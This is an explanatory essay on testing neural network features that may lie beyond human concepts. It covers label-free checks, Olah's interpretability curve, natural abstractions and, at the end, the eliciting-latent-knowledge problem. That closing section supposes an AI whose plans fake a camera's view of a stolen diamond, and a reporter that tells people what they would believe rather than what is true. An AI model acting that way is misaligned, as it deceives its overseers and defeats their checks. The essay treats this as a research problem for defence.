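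Boge takes the Actually Smart Hans problem seriously but is sceptical that alien concepts explain adversarial examples. Boge imagines an escaped convict who gets past a police officer by putting on a tiny amount of make-up. One could say that the officer has an alien concept of the convict's face, but it would be more natural to say that the officer is bad at recognising it. Boge also imagines that Alex, a parrot famous for naming colours and shapes, calls a yellow ellipse round but fails when the ellipse is slightly longer and darker. Alex would then seem to have learned to group certain sights together without having a concept of roundness, let alone an alien one.

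Experts may fail to label a unit because they have missed a simple concept. The unit that seemed to mix cats and cars, for example, may just detect pointy objects, as Cammarata now thinks. Failure to find a label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is beyond human concepts. Some units in the networks with random weights also get poor labels, and nobody would take that as a sign of superhuman knowledge.

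However, people would be equally wrong to dismiss a feature because they cannot recognise it. Buckner gives the example of birds with an extra type of colour receptor, which may see real and striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. Buckner also warns against assuming that a feature must be either signal or noise, because it could be an artefact. A lens flare in a photograph is a product of the camera, but it reliably indicates where the light is coming from. Someone who did not know how lenses work could use flares to make excellent predictions while wrongly believing that the scene contained a glowing disc. Buckner argues that researchers do not yet have a theory that explains the artefacts of neural networks as optics explains lens flares.

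Anyone who claims that the recipe unit detects an unknown property should therefore say what result would count against the claim. They might predict that a separately trained network will also group the sermons and repair manuals with those 40 recipes. If the grouping were just noise, the prediction would probably fail, and researchers can test it without naming the property.

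## Which tests work without a human concept?

Even without a name for a unit's feature, researchers can test whether the unit helps predict something they can check, whether changing the unit changes the network's behaviour, and whether other networks have the same feature or can learn it.

An automated test can still depend on human concepts. Klindt and colleagues replaced the volunteers in their picture test with a program that measures how similar two pictures look, but they validated the program by checking that it agreed with people. If a unit's pictures share something that people cannot see, the program will probably give the unit a low score too.

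### Does the unit help predict an outcome?

People may have records of something a feature would help predict, even if they have no records of the feature itself. Suppose a unit in a network that monitors aircraft engines fires on some of them, and engineers cannot work out why. The airline can still look up which engines failed within a year.

The unit might fire on old engines, which engineers already know are risky, so the test should compare engines that look equally risky by existing checks. Suppose 5,000 engines each have an estimated 2% chance of failing, and 100 do fail. The unit fires on 250 of them, whether or not they fail. If it added nothing to the existing checks, about five of those 250 would fail. If 30 fail, the engines it picked out failed at six times the expected rate, although nobody knows what they have in common.

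The researchers should then repeat the test at another airline without adjusting the unit. Some loss of accuracy is normal. For example, Korot and colleagues' network for predicting sex from retinal photographs lost less than a quarter of its advantage over chance on photographs from another hospital.

If the engine unit passes at both airlines, it carries information about failures that the engineers did not have. It could be detecting an unknown kind of wear, or marks left by a workshop that repairs engines badly. Either would predict failures, but the marks would stop predicting them if the workshop's repairs improved and its marks stayed the same.

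Acting on the unit's warnings can also make it hard to tell whether they were right. Once engineers start repairing the engines it fires on, many that would have failed no longer do. To keep measuring the unit's accuracy, the engineers would have to leave some of those engines unrepaired, which few airlines would accept.

Other outcomes are much easier to check. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. They don't have to follow the model's reasoning. Breaking full-strength HAWK is still infeasible, so running the code directly tests the attack only on the weakened version.

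### Does changing the unit change the network's behaviour?

Researchers who have a network's weights can also change one unit and leave the rest of the layer alone. With the unit's direction u scaled to length one, they replace the layer's activations f(x) with

f(x) − (f(x)·u)u.

This makes the unit's response zero on every input and leaves all directions at right angles to u unchanged. To strengthen the unit, they add a multiple of u instead.

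The researchers can predict the effect of removing the unit without labeling it. If the engine network relies on the unit, removing it should lower the estimated risk for the 250 engines on which it fired and make little difference to the other 4,750. The researchers should also remove random directions, scaled to change the activations by the same amount. If that lowers the estimates for the 250 engines just as much, the network may simply be sensitive to damage.

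A pass shows that the network uses the unit, but not that the unit tracks anything real. For example, one classifier often mistook frying pans for woks after researchers added noodles to the picture. They changed the picture rather than a unit, but the same reasoning applies. The noodles influenced the network's answer even though the pan was still a frying pan.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. If several units carry the same information, removing one will have little effect. A very large change can produce activations that never occur on real inputs and behaviour that the network would not normally show.

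The test is more informative when researchers also compare the altered network's answers with outcomes. If removing the unit makes the network worse at predicting which engines will fail at the second airline, then the network uses the unit and the unit makes its predictions more accurate. If the network's estimates change but become no less accurate, the unit may be more like the noodles.

### Do other networks have the same feature?

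How much we learn from finding a feature twice depends on what changed between the two searches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, using the same data in the same order, and varied only the random starting weights.

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time making the average cosine similarity of the pairs as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity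 of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

Two autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia 160M had about 33,000 features each and shared only 42% of them. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

The language model was identical every time, so it can't be the cause. Many different lists of directions can rebuild its activations fairly well, and the random start affects which list training finds. The type of autoencoder matters too. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used a different type, with fewer features, found that more than 90% of the features were shared.

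Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature it was matched with in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. An interpretable feature can therefore fail to reappear, so a failed replication is only weak evidence that a feature is spurious.

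Separately trained networks may still represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Some of the evidence for this turned out to be a side effect of the networks' size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some common similarity scores rise with the number of neurons in a layer, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

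To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions and recalculated the score. They took a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If the correct pairing scores s, and a perfect score is 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 shrinks to 0.14 if τ is 0.30.

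They applied this correction to 204 pairings of an image network with a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. CKA, a common measure, compares the overall geometry of two representations. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure finds the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in the image network and of its caption in the language model, and counts how many they share. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. These correlations show how closely agreement follows capability, not how much the networks agree. More capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces conflicting results about convergence to researchers' different criteria.

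Agreement about neighbours doesn't show that any particular unit will reappear. To test whether the unit that fires on 40 recipes and 60 other texts reappears, researchers could search a second network for a unit that fires on 50 of those 100 texts, then check whether it also fires on the other 50. They need to hold back half the texts because a search through thousands of units can find a good match by chance.

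### Why networks can agree and still be wrong

Two networks that learn from the same photographs can make the same mistake. In the dog example, both might learn to recognise the carpet of a show ring instead of the malamute standing on it. Training more networks on those photographs will not help if the carpet and the breed always occur together. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a sparse autoencoder learning to rebuild activations cannot, without further assumptions, reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

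Suppose a second network trained on the same data would learn the unit's feature 80% of the time if the feature were real, 80% of the time if it came from a flaw in the data, and 5% of the time if it were an accident of the first network's random start. Finding the feature in the second network multiplies the odds that it is real rather than an accident by 16, but doesn't change the odds that it is real rather than the result of a flaw. If the second network had instead learned from separately collected data, in which the same flaw would produce the feature only 10% of the time, finding it would also multiply the odds that it is real rather than the result of a flaw by eight.

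Separate collections are not always independent, however. American hospitals may take X-rays in similar ways, and large language models learn from much of the same internet text.

Networks can also be similar because people designed them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 for language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The models with random weights had learned nothing about the world, though layer size can inflate CKA, so both scores may be too high. The trained models agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that, without a stronger test, researchers who rely on convergence may mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation.

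### Can another network learn the feature?

Researchers can also try to teach the feature to a network that lacks it. They record when the unit fires, train a student network to predict this on some inputs, and test it on others. A control student trains on the same inputs with the unit's responses shuffled. If only the first student succeeds, the unit follows some pattern that a network can learn from examples. A unit that fired only on 100 texts picked at random would fail this test, because learning half of those texts wouldn't help the student predict the other half.

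But a student can also learn to copy a useless unit, such as one that detects carpets, so a better test is whether the student improves at a task. The researchers used this test to filter AlphaZero's candidate ideas.

The relabelling experiment on adversarial examples shows that one network can transfer features to another that people can barely see, if at all. However, all the photographs came from one dataset, so the second network may have learned a peculiarity of that dataset.

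Researchers can also join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, a method called model stitching. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes it as a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable. If the combined network works well, its later layers can use what the early layers provide. Stitching tests a whole layer at once, so it cannot confirm a single feature. To test one unit, researchers could give its activation to a second engine network as an extra input and check whether that network predicts failures better, but this would again be checking an outcome.

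### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. If the proof passes, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, so people can accept it without understanding the argument.

Machine-checked proofs are most useful when nobody can test the result by running it. Along with the HAWK attack, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. The AES attack needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, far too many to carry out. On 30 November 2026 the company released four papers on lattice cryptography, which aims to protect data even from quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found the results. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic published machine-checked proofs with the papers, and Root.cz's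 *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the main claims were formalised in Lean.

The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run it at scale. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on such a computer would not break the smallest versions of the standards, according to a preliminary assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. Without a formal proof, experts would have to look for mistakes by hand, as they did in April 2024 after a paper claimed a different quantum algorithm for a lattice problem. Members of the Lean community thought it was too early to formalise that paper, and within days they learned of a bug that its author did not know how to fix.

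People still have to understand the theorem. Anthropic's algorithm is "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods, which means it is faster once keys are large enough. Suppose one method takes 2^(n/4) steps for a key of size n, and another takes n^(log₂ n). At n = 64, they take 2¹⁶ and 2³⁶ steps, so the second is about a million times slower. At n = 1,024, they take 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so the second is far faster. A proof that the second is asymptotically faster would be correct, but it would not make a key of size 64 any easier to break. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications that people attribute to it.

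A small change in the wording of a theorem can also make its proof worthless. "There is a fast program that finds every secret key" would be alarming, but "For every secret key, there is a fast program that finds it" is trivial, because a program can just print that key. Lean would also accept a proof of the trivial version.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, tested ways to catch formal statements that differ in meaning from the original. Checking that the statement was well formed caught 41.2% of them, and using a language model as a judge caught 63.3%. Their own method, which compares what follows from each statement and what would imply it, caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the correct statements.

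Even when the theorem is the right one, the explanation people read may differ from the proof Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true theorem and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof without the error. They also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the Lean code uses five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but this doesn't establish that the paper correctly explains why it is true.

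Formal proof can also work if people can define exactly what a unit should detect. Researchers might prove from a network's weights that a unit fires on exactly the grids with an odd number of white squares, without intuitively grasping how the network counts them. They could not prove that a unit detects malamutes or Alzheimer's disease, because nobody has exactly defined either in terms of the network's input.

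### Why the outcome check matters more than the kind of gap

Outside mathematics, the most important question is usually whether people can check an outcome.

| | People can check an outcome | People cannot check an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature beyond perception** | Slight differences in brightness reveal a patient's sex in an unclear retinal photograph. Patient records confirm the answer. | A network treats a faint tremor in a voice as a sign that the speaker is hiding something. Amplification can confirm the tremor, but no record shows what the speaker was thinking. |
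| **Feature beyond concepts** | AlphaZero chooses a move because of a pattern that no player recognises. Results of games can show whether such moves help. | A unit fires on 40 recipes and 60 other texts. Researchers can test whether the network uses it and whether other networks have it, but not whether it tracks anything real. |

In principle, the tremor is easier to investigate than AlphaZero's pattern, because a clearer recording would let everyone hear it. But they still wouldn't know whether the speaker was hiding something. Chess players may never understand the pattern, but they can test whether it helps win games by comparing AlphaZero's results with and without it.

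Whether a feature is beyond human perception or beyond human concepts matters more when people want to know what it means. Amplification may turn a faint signal into something they already understand, whereas a thousand won games would not teach them AlphaZero's pattern. The wins would show that the pattern is useful in the kinds of position that arose in those games, but players still could not tell in advance where it might mislead them.

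## Do more capable models move further from human concepts?

Testing an unlabeled unit takes more work than reading a label, and it reveals less about where the unit might mislead people. How often people will need such tests depends partly on whether networks rely less on human concepts as they improve. In 2019, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described Chris Olah's conjecture about this in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warned that his account was an interpretation and might not match Olah's beliefs exactly.

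### Olah's curve

The conjecture is a graph with a model's strength on the horizontal axis and how easy it is to understand on the vertical axis. The curve starts high because the simplest models are easy to understand. Linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a single number that anyone can read. The curve then drops because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused approximations instead.

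With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to understand than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He expected the curve to rise until models reached about human level, then fall permanently as they began to use concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger suspected that an overseer with AI assistance might avoid this final drop.

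According to 80,000 Hours, Olah still thought in 2021 that large models might become easier to understand in some ways, which fits the rising part of the curve.

Much of the evidence about the curve concerns only how crisp units are, meaning how far each responds to one thing, and not whether people have a concept for that thing. "Human level" also depends on the task. Chess programs passed it decades ago, so if Olah is right, the curve's final drop should appear in chess networks long before it appears in networks that recognise furniture.

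### Why networks and people might share concepts

The best-known argument for convergence is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on the other side of the room takes only a few summaries, such as its temperature and pressure, because the details of individual collisions soon stop mattering. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the world works this way, that ordinary human concepts are such summaries, and that very different learning systems will find the same ones.

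Wentworth and David Lorell later made part of this precise. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the parts of what an agent observes. A summary Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Once the agent knows Λ, the parts carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- The agent can work out Λ even if any one of the parts is missing.

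Suppose the parts are ten batches of tosses, a thousand per batch, all with the same bent coin, and Λ is the coin's bias. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from another, and any nine batches are enough to estimate the bias closely. If two agents make the same predictions about the batches and each has a summary that meets both conditions, each summary approximately determines the other. The summaries may express the same bias in different forms, such as a probability and odds.

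This result applies only when both agents observe the same parts and predict them equally well, and it doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. For example, if two coins land the same way three times out of four, no summary can both explain the correlation between them and be reliably inferred from either coin alone.

Most tests of convergence compare networks with each other. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the same features form in networks with different designs and training data, and that even the weights connecting those features match. Some of the simpler visual features also resemble findings from neuroscience. In CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, Olah's team found a neuron that fires for photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and for his written name. Neuroscientists had already found neurons in people that respond in the same way to the actress Halle Berry.

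The Spider-Man neuron is weak evidence that the world itself leads learners towards human concepts, because people wrote the captions CLIP learned from. Curve detectors are better evidence, since captions hardly ever mention the curves in a picture. Gröger and colleagues found that stronger models are increasingly similar in which pictures they represent as alike. This is also limited evidence for human concepts, because networks can share a grouping that people don't use.

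### Why better models might group things differently

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect AI concepts to diverge from human ones. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the one people use reflects their own needs and the structure of their brains. For some tasks, there may also be concepts more useful than any people have. Finally, the true structure of the world may be very different from the human picture of it, in which case a better model of the world will be less familiar to people.

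Differences in senses, aims and computing power could all move a network's concepts away from human ones. A network that receives infrared light can group things by differences people can't see. A vet groups dogs by breed because breeds get different diseases, but a network that only has to predict how much food a kennel needs might have little use for breed once it has each dog's weight. People can also keep only a few things in mind at once, so they benefit from concepts they can apply by considering only a few things. A network that can add up a thousand small considerations has less need of such concepts.

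Limited computing power can also work against new concepts. The same essay points out that inventing concepts takes resources and that using them may take more. For example, nobody uses quantum mechanics to calculate the path of a cannonball. But an advanced concept can make hard problems easy once someone has learned it, and the resources required matter less to a system with more computing power.

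According to the essay, whether more capable models move further from human concepts will probably depend on the subject. Physicists have replaced most of the concepts the ancient Greeks used for the basic structure of matter, but people still think about dogs in much the same way. So a very capable system might invent new physics and mathematics while still recognising dogs, tables and chairs by the features people use.

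That is plausible for tables, because people decide what counts as a table, so no cue can be more accurate than the ones they judge by. It is less convincing for dog breeds, because a pedigree or DNA test can establish the breed. A network could still be trying to identify malamutes, a human category, but find a better cue for them than any breeder knows.

### Are larger vision models easier to understand?

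*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people find the units of larger networks easier to understand. It compared nine image networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. Volunteers took the test that Klindt and colleagues describe, in which they see examples for a unit and then choose which of two new pictures excites it more. The experiment collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

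People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were natural photographs. They were no more accurate on networks with more weights or more training pictures, and they were slightly less accurate on the two most recent designs than on InceptionV1. Olah's comparison of AlexNet with InceptionV1 may still be right, but interpretability did not keep rising after InceptionV1.

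The scores also depended on the test being easy. The two new pictures were normally the ones in the collection that activated the unit most and least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme pictures, the easiest of which came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply, so people had understood what activates a unit most but not how it behaves in general. Volunteers who had seen computer-generated pictures instead of photographs did little better than chance.

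Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the pictures that excite a unit most with pictures from the middle of its range, which contain almost no information about what it responds to. Volunteers should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. In the 2023 results, volunteers scored 83% for the first network and 80% for the second, but the second comes out ahead when each network's baseline is subtracted.

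Colin and colleagues therefore designed two new tasks. In one, volunteers see what activates a feature and then click on the part of a new picture where they think it activates. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features from the final stage of six networks, choosing those that mattered most to each network's classification of a fixed set of 559 pictures. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

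| Network | What it learned from | Click score (guessing = 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | Pictures with class names | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Pictures with class names | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

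The last four are foundation models, and all scored below ViT-B, which is similar in size. One interpretation from Colin and colleagues is that foundation models perform well partly because they develop "superhuman" features that people cannot easily understand.

The training objective may explain the gap equally well. ViT-S and ViT-B learned to sort pictures into classes that people had named, so features near the end of those networks would be expected to match human categories. A feature can also be hard to understand without being superhuman, and the test did not establish that any of the features detects something better than people do.

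Colin and colleagues also conclude that ease of understanding is unrelated to performance, because none of its correlations with three measures of performance was statistically significant. But they tested only six networks, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant. The correlations with classification and segmentation (outlining the objects in a picture) ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, which suggests but does not establish that stronger models are harder to understand. The correlations with the third task, telling individual objects apart, were close to zero.

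Two other properties predicted the scores better. People understood features more easily when the features fired in a small part of the picture (a correlation of 0.91 with the click score). They also did better with networks that matched human judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass (0.84). Matching human judgments of fine visual detail made no clear difference.

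DINOv3 is among the strongest of the six models, and its training encourages features that fire in small areas. It scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the click task. If this training explains the higher score, designers can influence how understandable a strong model is, and capability alone doesn't determine where it falls on Olah's curve.

### Human concepts inside chess networks

The scores in these experiments can't show that a network has passed human level, because people supplied the class names for the pictures. Chess programs have clearly passed human level. Lomasov and colleagues looked for human concepts in a network with 270 million weights that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tried to detect six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), from the network's activations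 at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18.

In the early layers, the best method detected well-defined concepts with about 80 to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65%, and guessing would give about 50%.

The researchers also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Experts had marked 40 positions for each concept. The best detectors trained on ordinary chess were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960, depending on the concept. Accuracy fell most for knight outposts, from 83.6% to 72.4%.

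Lomasov and colleagues conclude that networks become more alien as they improve, but they compared layers of one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. The later layers have to produce a move and may discard information they no longer need, which wouldn't by itself make what remains alien.

The Chess960 result even suggests the opposite. Human concepts were harder to detect in this variant, which the network plays worse than standard chess, at closer to an amateur's level. This difficulty could belong to the confused part of Olah's curve rather than the alien part.

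McGrath and colleagues came closer to testing the curve by following AlphaZero through its training. Human concepts became easier to detect at first, but material, the value of a player's pieces, later became harder to detect. This fits the rise and fall that Olah described, though the fall was found for only one concept in one program. The fall could also mean that AlphaZero had learned to combine material with other considerations, as strong human players do.

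### Readable neurons in language models

The most optimistic evidence comes from language models. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The network has not changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

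Cammarata's 90% estimate applies to the "poles" (the positive and negative sides) of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model. About 7% of the poles have two related functions, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

The difference between 70% and 90% doesn't establish the rising part of Olah's curve, because the first figure counts neurons and the second counts poles. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one main job in only 81% of neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi also warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

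Cammarata and Neel Nanda also disagree about what counts as "one main job". Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". He sees these as offshoots of one original pattern, which the neuron extended during training. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks this kind of definition is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still mix meanings. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary.

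Shone and Dunlap support part of the claim with their finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Arora and colleagues' comparison of neurons with sparse autoencoders gives less support, because people can fail to understand every part of a description even when it has only a few parts.

Even if Cammarata is right about Qwen3-32B, language models are a poor place to look for alien concepts. They learn from text that people wrote, and the best way to predict what a writer will say next is often to use the writer's own concepts. We should therefore expect many readable units in even a very capable language model. AlphaZero learned from its own games and Pleiades from DNA, so neither had this reason to develop human concepts. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, which could in principle reward groupings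 that no writer has used.

People may also notice what they can name and overlook the rest. If the ten texts that most strongly activate the recipe unit are all recipes, an auditor who reads only those ten will record that the unit mainly detects recipes and miss the sermons and repair manuals that also activate it. Colin and colleagues found that confidence does not prevent such mistakes. Volunteers were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though these were among the hardest to understand of the six networks' features.

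The unexplained remainder could also be important. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2% to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Many may have ordinary explanations that nobody has thought of yet. But Olah has raised the possibility that much of what networks contain is "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

### Are all concepts stored as directions?

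Nearly all of this research looks for concepts in single neurons or directions, and many networks represent some things this way. The *strong feature hypothesis* holds that directions account for everything a network computes, and that each direction has one meaning that people can understand on its own. If that were true, researchers could in principle understand a network by listing all its features, a hope that Elhage and colleagues have discussed.

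There may be no single correct list of a network's features, which makes models hard to compare. "Dog" seems to be a single concept, but so does "greyhound", and a larger sparse autoencoder can divide features more finely. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A large enough autoencoder might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". At the extreme, it could learn a separate feature for every input. If researchers found more strange, narrow features in a stronger model, they would have to rule out a larger autoencoder as the cause.

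Some parts of a computation also have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter to track the repetitions. Someone who looked only at the inputs that make the counter reach seven might find that they have nothing in common and decide that the counter represents an alien concept. Any programmer who saw what the counter does in the program would understand it immediately.

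A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a concept. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. If a chess player had to look up a rule before every move, they would need another rule for applying the first one, and so on without end. At some point, the player must know how to act without consulting a rule. AlphaZero may choose one move over another because its search examined thousands of continuations and the average result was better. The network may have no direction that represents the reason for that choice.

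If the strong feature hypothesis is wrong, a model could become far more capable without acquiring any alien concepts, and people could still be unable to follow it. Its units might all be familiar, while its new ability came from how thousands of them work together. Current methods cannot reliably distinguish such a model from one that stores its knowledge in directions that match no human concept.

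## Can an AI be made to report knowledge that humans have no concept for?

People could ask an AI what it knows instead of examining its units one by one, but it is hard to get an honest answer when nobody can check it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the name ELK for the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it knows about things its questioners cannot observe.

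### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to work the vault's complicated machinery, so an AI does it. Part of the AI is a predictor, which uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good ones.

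Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge a plan only by its video. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it as a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of a diamond. If the two videos look the same, the search won't favor the first plan. Extra cameras help only until the AI finds a plan that fakes the view from all of them, and Christiano and colleagues don't want owners to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

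The predictor must in some sense know about the screen, or it could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know", but they list some signs of knowledge. One is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation improves the AI's predictions.

### Two reporters that get the same score

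An obvious way to extract this knowledge is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal activity. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes they cannot follow.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

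One reporter, the *direct translator*, works out the human's variables from the predictor's. It finds the points the diamond occupies and checks whether they are inside the vault. Another, the *human simulator*, uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
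|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters differ only in the third row, which people cannot label correctly in the training data. The reporters score the same on everything people can label correctly. If people sometimes mislabel a scene, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

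Christiano and colleagues look for better training data. For example, one person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera to fool a second person, and then label the scene. A reporter that simulates the second person would get the scene wrong, but one that simulates an extremely careful person, who checks for every trick people could think of, would get it right. It would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody has discovered. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a reporter could then simulate the better-informed people, and the AI might still know something they don't.

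Another approach is to penalise the human simulator for how it works instead of what it answers. The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's variables and human concepts, so a penalty for complexity might favour the translator. But if the predictor has many variables that are very unlike human ones, the dictionary could be more complicated than the model of a human, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

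### When the two models have different variables

Christiano and colleagues call a difference between an AI's concepts and a person's an ontology mismatch. An AI might think in atoms where people think in solid objects. Or it might make predictions about society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes. They worry most about messier cases, in which people would not recognise the AI's variables as abstractions at all. They did not know how much this matters, and said that finding the correspondence between the AI's model of the world and the human one could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

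An AI that thinks in atoms may have no variable for "diamond", but people can still ask whether the diamond is in the vault, and the question has a right answer. In symbols, the human's variable h is some function t of the AI's variables,

h = t(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ),

and the direct translator has to compute t. The function may be horribly complicated, but everyone knows what its output means.

A feature beyond human concepts creates the opposite problem, because the AI has a variable that people lack. Suppose the network that monitors aircraft engines has a variable w for a type of wear that no engineer has described. An engineer asks what is wrong with an engine, and the AI could reply in several ways:

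- "w is 0.7." This is accurate, but the engineer learns nothing from it.
- "The bearings are worn." This names the most similar fault that engineers know, but the bearings are fine.
- "Something you have no name for." This is true of a great many things.
- "This engine is six times as likely to fail this year as others that look equally risky." The engineer can understand and eventually check this, but it leaves out the cause.

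The reply about the bearings is misleading, but it isn't obvious which of the other replies an honest AI should give, or whether any of them would count as reporting what it knows. The diamond case doesn't raise this doubt, because anyone who opened the vault and looked would know whether the AI had answered honestly. People lack only the observation when the gap is perceptual, but they may also not know what to ask when it is conceptual.

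### Asking only about consequences

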